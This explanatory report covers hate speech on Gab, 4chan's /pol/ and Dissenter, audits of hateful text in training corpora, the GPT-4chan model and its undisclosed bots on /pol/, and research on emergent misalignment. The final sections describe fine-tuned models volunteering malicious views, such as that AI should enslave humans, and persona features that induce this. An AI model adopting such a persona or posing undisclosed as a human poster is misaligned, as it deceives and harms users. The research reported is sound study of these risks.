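The researchers started with 2,769 users who had each written at least ten posts containing one of 45 hateful terms. To find hateful users who avoided those terms or posted mostly pictures, they gave the 2,769 a score of 1 and everyone else 0, then repeatedly moved each user's score toward the scores of the people they reposted. For example, if a third of Carol's posts are reposts of Alan and the rest are her own, her new score is one third of Alan's plus two thirds of her old one. If Alan starts at 1 and reposts nobody, Carol's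 score rises from 0 to 0.33 after one round and to 0.87 after five.

After five rounds, the researchers classified users with scores of at least 0.75 as hateful and those with scores up to 0.25 as non-hateful, leaving out anyone with fewer than five posts. This gave 2,290 hateful and 58,803 non-hateful users. Carol would count as hateful even if she had reposted only Alan's recipes. The method can also miss hateful users, since a person who wrote many slurs but mostly reposted harmless accounts would lose points. Still, it worked well overall. Two people checked a sample, and of the accounts classified as hateful, one judged 87% to be hateful and the other 93%.

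The hateful group made up 0.67% of users but wrote 27% of all posts. To compare how far posts spread, the researchers reconstructed cascades, each made up of an original post and its chain of reposts. Gab's data don't show where users saw a post before sharing it, so the researchers assumed that each user got it from the first person they followed who had posted it.

Posts by hateful users spread further on average, but most posts in both groups, about 90%, got no reposts. Counting the author, the average cascade (a post and its reposts) involved 1.28 people for hateful users and 1.21 for non-hateful users. That is 28 reposters per 100 posts for hateful users and 21 for the others, a difference of one third. Cascades from hateful users also had longer chains of reposts, with an average depth of 0.13 against 0.09, and grew faster at first. The largest cascade, with 602 people, came from a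 non-hateful user.

Hateful users also got more likes, averaging 2.6 per post compared with 1.5. They got more dislikes too, but only about one for every 20 likes.

Popularity may explain much of the difference in spread. Non-hateful users outnumbered hateful ones by almost 26 to one overall, but by only about six to one among Gab's best-connected accounts. Hateful users were therefore about four times as common in that group as their overall numbers would predict. Mathew and colleagues cited the six-to-one ratio as a reason to doubt that popularity explained the difference. Hateful users may have become popular more because they posted often than because their posts were hateful. They posted eleven times as often as non-hateful users and gained followers 2.6 times as fast.

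In *Free speech or Free Hate Speech?*, Israeli and Tsur (2022) found a similar concentration using an improved version of the method, which kept the scores of the original hateful users fixed. The users they called "hate mongers" made up 10% of active Gab users and produced 71% of all content, hateful or not. They had a median of 160 followers, about four times the median for other users.

Later data suggest that how far a Gab post spreads depends more on who wrote it than on how hateful it is. Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023), in *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, studied 322,561 Gab posts from October 2020 to September 2021. Users with at least five hateful posts started 88% of the cascades with a volume above 50. Hateful posts did not produce significantly larger cascades than harmless ones, and hateful users' harmless posts tended to spread furthest.

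Goel and colleagues attribute this to echo chambers, which they define as groups of connected users who post about several of the same topics. Hateful users outside these groups had cascades about as small as less hateful users did. They also found almost no relationship between hatefulness and follower counts, which suggests that popularity is not the explanation. But frequent posters are more likely both to reach five hateful posts and to belong to an echo chamber, so how often users post could still explain part of the result.

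The reach of a person's posts is a poor measure of how dangerous that person is. Mathew and colleagues' data included the account of the Pittsburgh gunman, who had 212 followers. About 41% of the accounts he followed belonged to the hateful group, and several of his posts discussed killing Jews. His average cascade involved 1.16 people, fewer than the average for non-hateful users.

### Fear speech

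Much of the material that did well on Gab contained few slurs. *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) studied fear speech, which is meant to make readers see a group as a threat to their existence. An example is "Northlanders have three children for every one of ours, and soon they will outvote us." Fear speech would often count as implicit hate under a broad codebook, but Saha and colleagues counted it separately from posts that insult or degrade a group.

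Four trained students and 103 crowd workers labeled about 10,000 Gab posts selected by keyword. They marked about 1,800 as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech, and could give a post both labels. They often disagreed (kappa was only 0.34). The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, and it found about 400,000 fear speech posts and 700,000 hate speech posts in a larger Gab collection covering October 2016 to mid-2018. In spot checks, a little over 70% of its confident labels were correct, so both totals could include many mistakes.

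Fear speech was milder in tone than hate speech, though not as mild as the phrase "almost zero toxic content" in the paper's abstract implies. Its average Perspective toxicity score in the labeled sample was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for hate speech and 0.47 for posts that were neither. A toxicity filter would therefore have trouble telling fear speech from the ordinary posts in this sample. Fear speech commonly included claims of violence by Muslims, Jewish control of the media and a genocide of white South Africans.

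To compare audiences, Saha and colleagues selected 479 users who posted the most fear speech and 483 who posted the most hate speech, excluding users who belonged in both groups. The fear speech group had significantly more followers and was more central in the network. But only 4% of the group's 2.6 million posts were fear speech, so people may have followed these users for their other posts.

The comparison of individual posts is more convincing. Fear speech posts averaged about five reposts and hate speech posts about three. The researchers also looked at 179 active users who posted neither kind but followed people from both groups. Fear speech made up 1.5% of the posts these users received and hate speech 2%, yet the users reposted an average of 1.10 fear speech posts and 0.28 hate speech posts. Relative to what they received, they were about five times as likely to repost fear speech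 as hate speech.

Fear speech may spread better than hate speech because it makes claims that readers can believe. In an experiment with 100 pairs of posts, most participants found the fear speech post more believable than the hate speech post in 69 pairs. This comparison favors fear speech, however, since many insults make no factual claim.

Fear speech also survived on more heavily moderated sites. The classifier labeled about 10,000 posts from 73 white supremacist Facebook pages as fear speech and only 196 as hate speech. On Twitter, it labeled about 400,000 of 4.1 million tweets as fear speech and 31,000 as hate speech. The tweets came from searches for typical fear speech topics, which favored fear speech. The classifier was also trained only on Gab posts. Still, the results fit the pattern on r/The_Donald, where most hate was implicit.

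### Dissenter

Gab launched Dissenter in February 2019 to let people comment on any web page, including pages whose owners had turned comments off. Only Dissenter's users could see the comments, and the page's owner could not remove them. Dissenter began as an extension for Firefox and Chrome. Mozilla and Google removed it from their extension stores within two months, saying people used it to post hate speech, so Gab released a separate browser.

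Rye and colleagues collected 1.68 million comments posted on 588,000 web addresses during Dissenter's first 14 months. About 101,000 people had accounts, but fewer than half had commented, and 14% of commenters wrote 90% of the comments. More than a fifth of the addresses were on YouTube. A quarter of users mentioned censorship in their profiles.

About 20% of Dissenter comments scored at least 0.5 for severe toxicity. That is less than the 27% that Papasavva and colleagues found on /pol/, but about twice the share among Reddit comments from accounts with the same usernames. People may have saved their worst comments for a site that would not delete them. However, the Dissenter and Reddit comments came partly from different people, because more than a third of the matched users had commented only on Dissenter and shared usernames don't always belong to the same person.

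The researchers also looked for a "hateful core" of users who followed each other on Gab, had written at least 100 comments and had a median toxicity of at least 0.3. They found 42 such users, 32 of them in a single connected group. Twitter had suspended at least seven of those 32 at some point, so bans may have helped bring the group together, but most of its members had no known suspension.

Followers seem to have mattered less on Dissenter than on Gab. Dissenter did not display follower lists, but people still wrote large numbers of toxic comments there. None of its ten best-connected users was among its most prolific commenters.

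## How fringe posts enter training data, and how much is there

A developer can train a language model on posts from Gab or /pol/ without meaning to. Web crawlers copy some posts directly from the two sites and pick up others that users have repeated on larger sites. Researchers have also released millions of posts as datasets, though a developer usually has to add those on purpose. The best recent estimate is that about one in 2,000 documents in a large open corpus is extremist or hateful. No one knows how much of that material first appeared on Gab or /pol/.

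### Web crawls and 4chan archives

Many developers get their web text from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, drew on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer. According to Baack, more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta also run their own crawlers.

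Common Crawl copies only part of the web. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion addresses, but each monthly crawl stopped at about three billion pages. Its crawler uses a score called harmonic centrality to choose which sites to visit, and takes more pages from sites with higher scores. Each site that links directly to a given site adds 1 to its score, each site two links away adds 1/2, each site three links away adds 1/3, and so on. If 100 sites link directly to a forum and another 1,000 are two links away, the forum gets 100 + 500 = 600 points from them. A link from a newspaper article condemning 4chan raises 4chan's score as much as a link from a site that praises it.

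Common Crawl tries to avoid spam but deliberately keeps hate speech. Its director told Baack that researchers might want to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country, which they couldn't do if Common Crawl had removed it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, the same policy makes the data less suitable for training language models, which might learn to produce harmful text. Common Crawl leaves the filtering to whoever uses its data.

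Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. Facebook and other large social networks have blocked Common Crawl for years, and The New York Times has done so more recently. A small fringe forum that allows the crawler may therefore contribute more text than a huge social network that blocks it.

A /pol/ thread stays online for little more than a week, including its time in 4chan's archive, so a monthly crawl would miss most threads even if it copied every page it found. Other websites save the threads, which can then stay at the same address for years, giving each new crawl another chance to copy them. Papasavva and colleagues mention 4plebs, which is designed for people to browse, and 4archive, which is only partly public. A developer who excludes 4chan but not these sites could still collect the same posts.

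### Released datasets

Papasavva and colleagues' 134.5 million /pol/ posts are much easier to collect. The researchers published them in 2020 as a single file, with one thread per line, that anyone can download for free. They wanted to preserve posts that 4chan had deleted and help others study the board and train hate-speech classifiers. Fair and Wesslen have published a similar collection of 37 million Gab posts.

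These datasets are unlikely to enter a corpus by accident, because Common Crawl collects mostly web pages. Someone has to download the datasets and add them to the training data. A developer who doesn't want them can therefore leave them out, which is not true of posts scattered across the web.

### Quotation, reposting and raids

Excluding Gab, 4chan and the archives from training data does not remove copies of their posts on other sites. Journalists repeat some posts, because an article that debunks a conspiracy theory usually has to describe it. Papasavva and colleagues note that news outlets traced several conspiracy theories to 4chan, including one about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. /pol/ users also take their language to other sites, most aggressively in raids.

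Hine and colleagues saw users start raids by posting a link to a target with the words "you know what to do". Others then harassed the target and brought back screenshots of the reaction. Because 4chan can ban people who openly call for raids, the researchers looked for signs of raiding elsewhere, in the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos linked in 10,809 /pol/ threads.

For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked between when the link appeared on /pol/ and the last post in the thread. The researchers searched for the peak in a window 20 times as long as that period, so if peaks fell at random, about 5% would have come during the thread. However, people tend to comment most when a video is new, which is also when /pol/ users are likely to link to it.

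Hine and colleagues then measured how closely the timing of the comments matched the timing of posts in the thread. They calculated the time difference between every post in the thread and every comment on the video, and took the most common difference as the lag. If the same people were posting in both places at once, the lag would be close to zero. Videos that received more hateful comments during the thread tended to have shorter lags. So did videos that shared many commenters with another video in the study, as one would expect if raiders reused their YouTube accounts.

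This is good evidence that raids took place, but Hine and colleagues did not claim they could identify individual raids. Some of the pattern could have another cause, such as a televised debate that made people post angrily on YouTube and /pol/ at the same moment without anyone moving between the two. They also did not study whether the comments ended up in training data.

### Early audits of OpenWebText and C4

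Fringe communities can also influence a corpus by choosing which pages go into it. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText is a public imitation of that corpus, with about eight million documents. It includes only pages linked from Reddit posts that had a score of at least 3 from users' votes.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) traced the links used to build OpenWebText back to the Reddit communities where people had posted them. At least 212,000 documents, or 3% of OpenWebText, came from links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's training data lacked web addresses, so the researchers matched its text with OpenWebText and found 2.3 million documents in both. At least 63,000 of these had been shared in banned or quarantined communities,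 including 40,000 in r/The_Donald and 4,000 in r/WhiteRights.

These documents are the pages users linked to, not what the users wrote about them. Many may be ordinary news articles, and people may have shared some of them in other communities too. Still, documents shared in the banned and quarantined communities were substantially more toxic than the rest. The minimum score was meant to select pages that people found worthwhile, but r/The_Donald's members could meet it by upvoting each other's links.

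Such choices can also affect later corpora. According to Baack, the research group EleutherAI trained a classifier to select pages from Common Crawl, using a similar corpus, OpenWebText2, as its example of good text. Reddit voters therefore influenced the selection of pages that none of them had linked to.

A 2023 investigation by The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, looked directly for fringe sites in C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which Google made by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot. Two of the reporters explain their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They started with the 1,000 largest sources, but these accounted for only 8% of the tokens, so they obtained data on all 15.7 million domains. They then spent days checking domain names that contained slurs, obscenities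 or references to pornography.

Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Stormfront, a white supremacist site, ranked 27,505th by number of tokens, and 4chan ranked 484,297th. 4chan's rank puts it in roughly the top 3% of domains. That rank covers all of 4chan's boards, not just /pol/, and excludes archives such as 4plebs, which have their own domains. Google had also removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, and few busy /pol/ threads would pass that filter.

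A site can rank high in C4 and still supply very little text. Kiwi Farms supplied 0.00004% of the tokens. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, that share would be 400,000 tokens, or about three novels. Notorious sites supply hardly any hateful text, but counting by source misses any hateful text that people wrote or copied on ordinary blogs and forums.

### How "Beyond the pale" searched for extremist speech

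In *Beyond the pale* (August 2026), Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated how much extremist speech a corpus contains by examining the documents themselves. They studied only one corpus, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens of English and was used to train the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Most of Dolma comes from widely used sources such as Common Crawl and C4, so they think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have learned from the same documents, but they could not check this for models with secret training data.

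Because experts disagree about what counts as extremism, the researchers used three definitions. The British government defines it as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or help others do so. Extremism researcher J.M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists typical traits of extremists, such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and willingness to use political violence.

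Nikolaev and Mattheis randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma. They asked four language models whether each document met each definition, and then whether it met any of the three. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rechecked every document that a model had flagged. The table shows the results for documents that met at least one definition.

| First model | Documents flagged | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
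| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 |

The number of documents flagged as extremist varied more than threefold across the four models, but the confirmed totals were much closer, partly because GPT-4o mini made all the final decisions. If it consistently misclassified certain kinds of text, all four totals would be wrong in the same direction. Llama was also inconsistent, flagging 1,356 documents using Berger's definition alone, more than when it could use any of the three definitions.

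### What the extremist documents contained

Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Ten of the 30 were extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six were hate speech without any of the usual extremist narratives.

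The other 14 documents show how hard this material is to classify. Four were news reports about extremism or terrorism, and four were violent or highly partisan without being extremist. Four more were political discussions from outside Europe and North America, which Mattheis could not judge without knowing the local context. One was an attempt to make extreme ideas seem normal, and one was harmless.

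The definitions selected different kinds of text. Of the ten documents chosen with Berger's definition, four were plain hate speech and two were extremist. The British definition produced five extremist documents and no plain hate speech. A page full of slurs might not meet any definition of extremism, so the study doesn't measure the total amount of hate speech in Dolma.

Some of the extremist texts were calm enough for a word list to miss. One promoted a book about South Africa after apartheid. It contained no slurs but described white farmers as victims of "(seemingly) systematic extermination". Nikolaev and Mattheis classified it as right-wing extremism, and it closely resembles the fear speech that spread well on Gab.

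None of the 30 texts promoted jihadist views. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly because governments have designated jihadist groups as terrorist organizations. The sample is too small to settle this. If one in ten extremist or hateful documents in Dolma were jihadist, a sample of 16 such documents would still contain none almost a fifth of the time.

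The 16 extremist or hateful documents each came from a different site. The sites included white nationalist blogs, conservative blogs, a satirical encyclopedia and an Israeli news site. Another was an archive where investigators had published leaked chats from extremist groups on Discord, a messaging service, which made the chats available to web crawlers. Another document, violent but not extremist, reads like a long series of comments on an online video about the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In a few documents, posts by several people ran together as if one person had written them, so a model would have trouble learning who was attacking whom and who was objecting.

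Most of the clearly extremist sites supplied only one document each to the whole sample, so blocking known sites would remove little of this material. Kiwi Farms supplied five. At that rate, Dolma would contain about 125,000 Kiwi Farms documents, though an estimate based on five documents could easily be off by a factor of two or three. None of the 16 documents came from 4chan or Gab, but the researchers looked up only the sources of those documents and Kiwi Farms, so the sample could still include pages from either site.

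### How much text is one document in 2,000?

GPT-4o mini confirmed roughly 200 documents, and about half of those that Mattheis read were extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore estimate that the sample contained about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. Because Mattheis read only 30 documents, the true share among the confirmed documents could be from about a third to 70%. Applied to Gemma's 217 documents, that range gives a rate between one in 2,600 and one in 1,300.

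The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because nobody checked the documents the models rejected. If one in 1,000 of those documents was extremist or hateful, the sample would contain about 200 more of them. That would triple the estimate, a larger change than the uncertainty in the reading would make.

Dolma contains about five billion documents besides computer code, so the estimate of one in 2,000 implies 2.5 million extremist or hateful documents. If they are of average length, they contain 0.05% of three trillion tokens, which is 1.5 billion tokens or about 1.1 billion words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost 26 years. Nikolaev and Mattheis point out that even if they overcounted tenfold, hundreds of thousands of documents would remain.

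If the average /pol/ post is 30 tokens long, the dataset released by Papasavva and colleagues contains about four billion tokens, well over twice the estimated amount of extremist and hateful text in Dolma. Most of those posts are not hate speech, going by the 24% that human coders found on /pol/ in 2019, but adding the dataset to a training corpus would greatly increase the amount of 4chan text in it.

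### Why earlier estimates were much higher

Earlier audits reported rates of hateful or toxic text at least 40 times as high. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) analyzed 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late-2020 crawl with three hate-speech detectors. Two were classifiers, which flagged 4.0% and 5.2% of pages. The third, a word list based on Hatebase, flagged 6.4% of pages when it required at least three matches and 17.8% when it required only one.

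False alarms probably account for much of the difference, since they inflate measured rates most where hate is rare. The two classifiers were trained on short posts from social media and web forums, not whole web pages. Many of the pages one of them flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages but did not estimate how often the classifiers were wrong.

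For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had GPT-4o classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl. They found that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic. Their "toxic" category includes sexual content and pages that promote self-harm, crime or misinformation, as well as hate, so these figures are not rates of hate speech.

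Mendu and colleagues also separated toxic pages from pages that only discuss a harmful subject, such as a news report about a riot. These "topical" pages were more common, at 3.4% to 10.6%. On pages that experts had labeled, GPT-4o found 61% of those that promoted hate or violence, and 73% of the pages it put in that category belonged there. It had particular trouble with news reports of hateful statements. Similarly, GPT-4o mini wrongly confirmed four news reports in Dolma as extremist.

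The three studies used different corpora and definitions, so they don't show that web text has become less hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis' estimate is the best guide to serious extremism because an expert checked some of the results. The total for all hate speech is probably higher, but the older detectors are too unreliable to measure the difference.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

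These audits were possible because the corpora, or close copies of them, were public. Developers of the leading commercial models have become more secretive. When Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it reported that 67% of the training data came from filtered Common Crawl text and 15% from C4. Baack writes that Meta did not disclose this information for Llama 2, nor did OpenAI for GPT-4, with companies citing "competitive reasons". Google said that half the training data for LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, came from public forums, but Gizmodo still described the model as "something of a black box".

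Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text each supplied. By that standard, a summary of C4 would have had to list 4chan. But the list would not show which boards or threads the developer used, or how many hateful posts remained after filtering.

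Outsiders can measure fringe content far better when a corpus is open. For *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of French, German, Italian and Swiss German text prepared for a Swiss language model. Indexing the German text took about eight hours, but most searches then took milliseconds. Because the index includes each document's web address, researchers could use the same method to count every page from 4chan, Gab or an archive such as 4plebs, instead of relying on a sample. They would miss posts copied to other sites unless they also searched for the wording.

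Outsiders can look for a closed model's training text only in the model's output. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite research in which people recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 by prompting it. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive /pol/ post word for word, the post or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. A post could also have been in the data even if the model doesn't reproduce it, because models memorize only some of their training text.

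## Fine-tuning a model on /pol/ posts

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned a language model on 134.5 million /pol/ posts and let it post on the board. The model, GPT-4chan, wrote much like a /pol/ user, as expected from its training. It is harder to determine whether such training also changes a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 on what researchers call emergent misalignment provide better evidence about this than GPT-4chan does.

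### How Kilcher made GPT-4chan

Kilcher started with GPT-J 6B, a free six-billion-weight base model from EleutherAI. According to his model card, *GPT-4chan*, he trained it for one epoch, or one pass through the data, following GPT-J's standard fine-tuning guide. He used the public /pol/ dataset from Papasavva and colleagues. The Next Web reports that Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system so the model could reply to a discussion.

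GPT-J, the base model for GPT-4chan, had not gone through post-training, so fine-tuning on /pol/ posts had no trained politeness or refusals to undo. GPT-4chan therefore shows what a base model learns from /pol/, but not how a post-trained chatbot would respond to the same training.

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how hateful GPT-4chan's output was. In the best-known test, Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, prompted the model with four ordinary tweets and described the results in a Hugging Face discussion, *Decision to Post*. One reply was a single racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Cramer judged three of the four results "off the rails" and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts Kilcher's bots had made were toxic.

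A sample of four is too small for that estimate. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Human coders found hate speech in 24% of the board's comments in 2019, and a model that reproduced its posts faithfully would produce hate speech about as often. At that rate, 30,000 posts would include about 7,000 hateful ones. Kilcher told Vice that his bots were milder than anything else on 4chan, but he gave no figures either.

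### Ten bots on /pol/

Kilcher connected the model to a program that posted its output on /pol/. The first bot ran for 48 hours. During the second 24 hours, nine more ran alongside it, and together the bots made over 15,000 posts, which Kilcher put at more than 10% of everything posted on the board that day. He then improved the bots and ran them for another day. In total, they made over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

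Sources differ on the period the 10% figure covers. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) applies it to the 15,000 posts from one day, while Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022) applies it to all 30,000 over two days. Both can be right if /pol/ gets about 150,000 posts a day, as The Next Web reports, since 15,000 posts a day would be 10% of the traffic over either period.

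/pol/'s country flags helped expose the first bot. Kilcher had routed its traffic through the Seychelles, according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), and users soon noticed that someone from a country of about 100,000 people was posting in many threads at all hours. They started threads about "seychelles anon" and argued over whether it was a bot, a government agent or a team of people.

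The other clue was the many replies with no text. People on /pol/ often post a picture without writing anything, and the model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't attach a picture. Kilcher said most users never realized that nine other bots had been posting too. After he turned them all off, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

Running the bots on /pol/ was a weak test of whether the model could pass for a person. Posts there are short, strangers write them, and readers expect some to be incoherent, so a bot's mistakes don't stand out. The Gradient (2022) found messages on Kilcher's Discord server suggesting that he had first planned a paper on the bots as a kind of Turing test, then dropped the idea. Such a paper would have needed counts of how often readers mistook the bots for people and people for bots.

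### Was GPT-4chan more truthful?

Kilcher also ran GPT-4chan through a standard set of language-model tests. On one of them, TruthfulQA, it scored higher than both GPT-J and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Kilcher highlighted this result and said in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. For example, one asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and some people wrongly answer that you get arthritis. Models learn such misconceptions by imitating human text, and Lin and colleagues found that larger models, which imitate it better, were generally less truthful. In the multiple-choice version, a model gets a point when it assigns the true answer a higher probability than any false answer.

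A model can therefore do worse than chance. If a question has one true answer and three false ones, a model that has learned the popular misconception will choose it every time and score 0%, while a model that chose at random would score 25%. Any training that weakens what the model has learned about the subject could raise its score toward 25% without teaching it anything true.

GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice version, about one answer out of 817 below the 22.6% expected from random guessing. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the score is indistinguishable from guessing, although The Gradient calls it worse than random. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored further below chance. The most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's higher score, as The Gradient argues, is that fine-tuning made GPT-J forget some common misconceptions. Training it on random strings of characters might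 have raised the score just as much.

Even the difference between GPT-4chan and GPT-J is less certain than the word "significantly" on Kilcher's model card implies. The card marks a difference as significant if it exceeds one standard error. Chance alone produces differences that large about a third of the time, and researchers normally require a difference of about two standard errors.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains nothing false, so "I don't know" and true but irrelevant remarks both pass. A model that had picked up /pol/ users' habit of ignoring the question could gain points that way. The grader was a version of GPT-3 trained to judge ordinary answers, and it may have misjudged replies in the style of 4chan. The test would have been better if human graders had counted only answers that were both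 true and informative. Comparing GPT-4chan with a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on an equal amount of text from an ordinary forum would also have improved it.

Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, considers GPT-4chan's benchmark result a legitimate contribution to AI research, because a test that ranks the model above less offensive ones can't be a good measure of truthfulness. The Gradient objects that Kilcher presented the score as evidence about the model, not the test. According to other reports, he acknowledged the test's shortcomings from the start.

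### The dispute over releasing it

Kilcher published his video on June 3, 2022 and, after contacting the company, put the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face staff debated whether to remove the model and at first kept it, because the model card included a warning about its output and they had switched off the feature for trying it in a browser. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that researchers could use the model to study "dark corners of the web" that were already in the training data of other models.

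Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, led the criticism. Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing it, but objected to Kilcher exposing /pol/'s users, many of them probably teenagers, to thousands of machine-written hateful posts without their consent. Oakden-Rayner also objected that anyone could download the model, and wanted models like it shared only with people who register and describe their project, as medical researchers often require for sensitive data.

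Within days, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access to the model, and then blocked downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published an open letter condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by July 5. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to help detect it, but condemned Kilcher for having the bots post over 30,000 times without identifying them as bots. Papasavva and Zannettou, two of the researchers who had released the /pol/ dataset, signed the letter.

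Vee asks how far responsibility extends, since Kilcher's project depended on a dataset, a model and a website that other people had made freely available. Vee also doubts that the "AI community" on whose behalf the letter was written exists, now that people with no university or employer to answer to can do this work at home.

Kilcher called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and asked for one concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan had caused and earlier free models could not have caused. He told Vice that nobody on 4chan had been "even a bit hurt". He had withheld the bots' code, which he considered the hard part, and said the model was too erratic to run a targeted campaign.

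His argument works better for the bots' effect on /pol/ than for the release. Many of the board's posts were already hateful, so three days of imitations probably changed little for its readers, though nobody compared threads with and without bots. Anyone could in principle have repeated the work with GPT-J and the public dataset, but it had taken Kilcher roughly three months, and downloading the model saved others most of that time. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, replied that people should answer for foreseeable harm without waiting for it to happen. The clearest documented harm was the stream of transphobic abuse that Oakden-Rayner received because of the dispute. Kilcher condemned the abuse.

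Kilcher later told The Verge that if he had to criticize himself, it would mostly be for starting the project, since he could have spent the time on something better for the community.

### A later model trained on cleaned-up posts

GPT-4chan has few documented successors. The most informative one comes from *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), in which researchers had a language model rewrite pairs of /pol/ messages to remove toxic language while keeping any facts about the world. They then fine-tuned a small model, Flash 8B, on the rewritten messages.

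The fine-tuned model answered 92% of questions correctly on a quiz about facts in the original posts, a better score than before fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, failed to identify 4% of the model's answers as machine-written before fine-tuning and 31% after. Much of what made GPT-4chan sound human may therefore have come from the casual way people write on forums, not from the slurs.

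The quiz came from the same rewriting process as the training text, so a high score shows that the model learned what the rewriter kept, but not how much the rewriter lost or whether the facts were true. The experiment also didn't test how training on the untreated posts would have affected the model.

### Emergent misalignment

GPT-4chan learned to write hateful posts by training on them. More surprisingly, training on one kind of bad text may make a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, named this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main chatbot model at the time, on answers to programming requests. Each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

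The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for it to teach a computer security class. The intentions implied by the training examples evidently mattered more than the code itself.

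The effect differs from removing a model's safeguards. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did so but did not become broadly malicious. Those trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit requests for harm, yet volunteered malicious opinions in ordinary conversation.

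Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, including malicious ones. If it is then trained to predict thousands of harmful answers, becoming more like a malicious character makes all of them more probable at once, without the model having to learn separately what is wrong with each. That character also has opinions on other subjects, so the model's behavior changes there too. The researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehavior most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

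The most relevant test casts doubt on whether /pol/ posts could have the same effect, although this account makes it plausible because the posts are full of malicious characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) began by producing the effect in four open models, fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with under 0.5% after training on good advice.

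They then looked for the features responsible by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. In one model, strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

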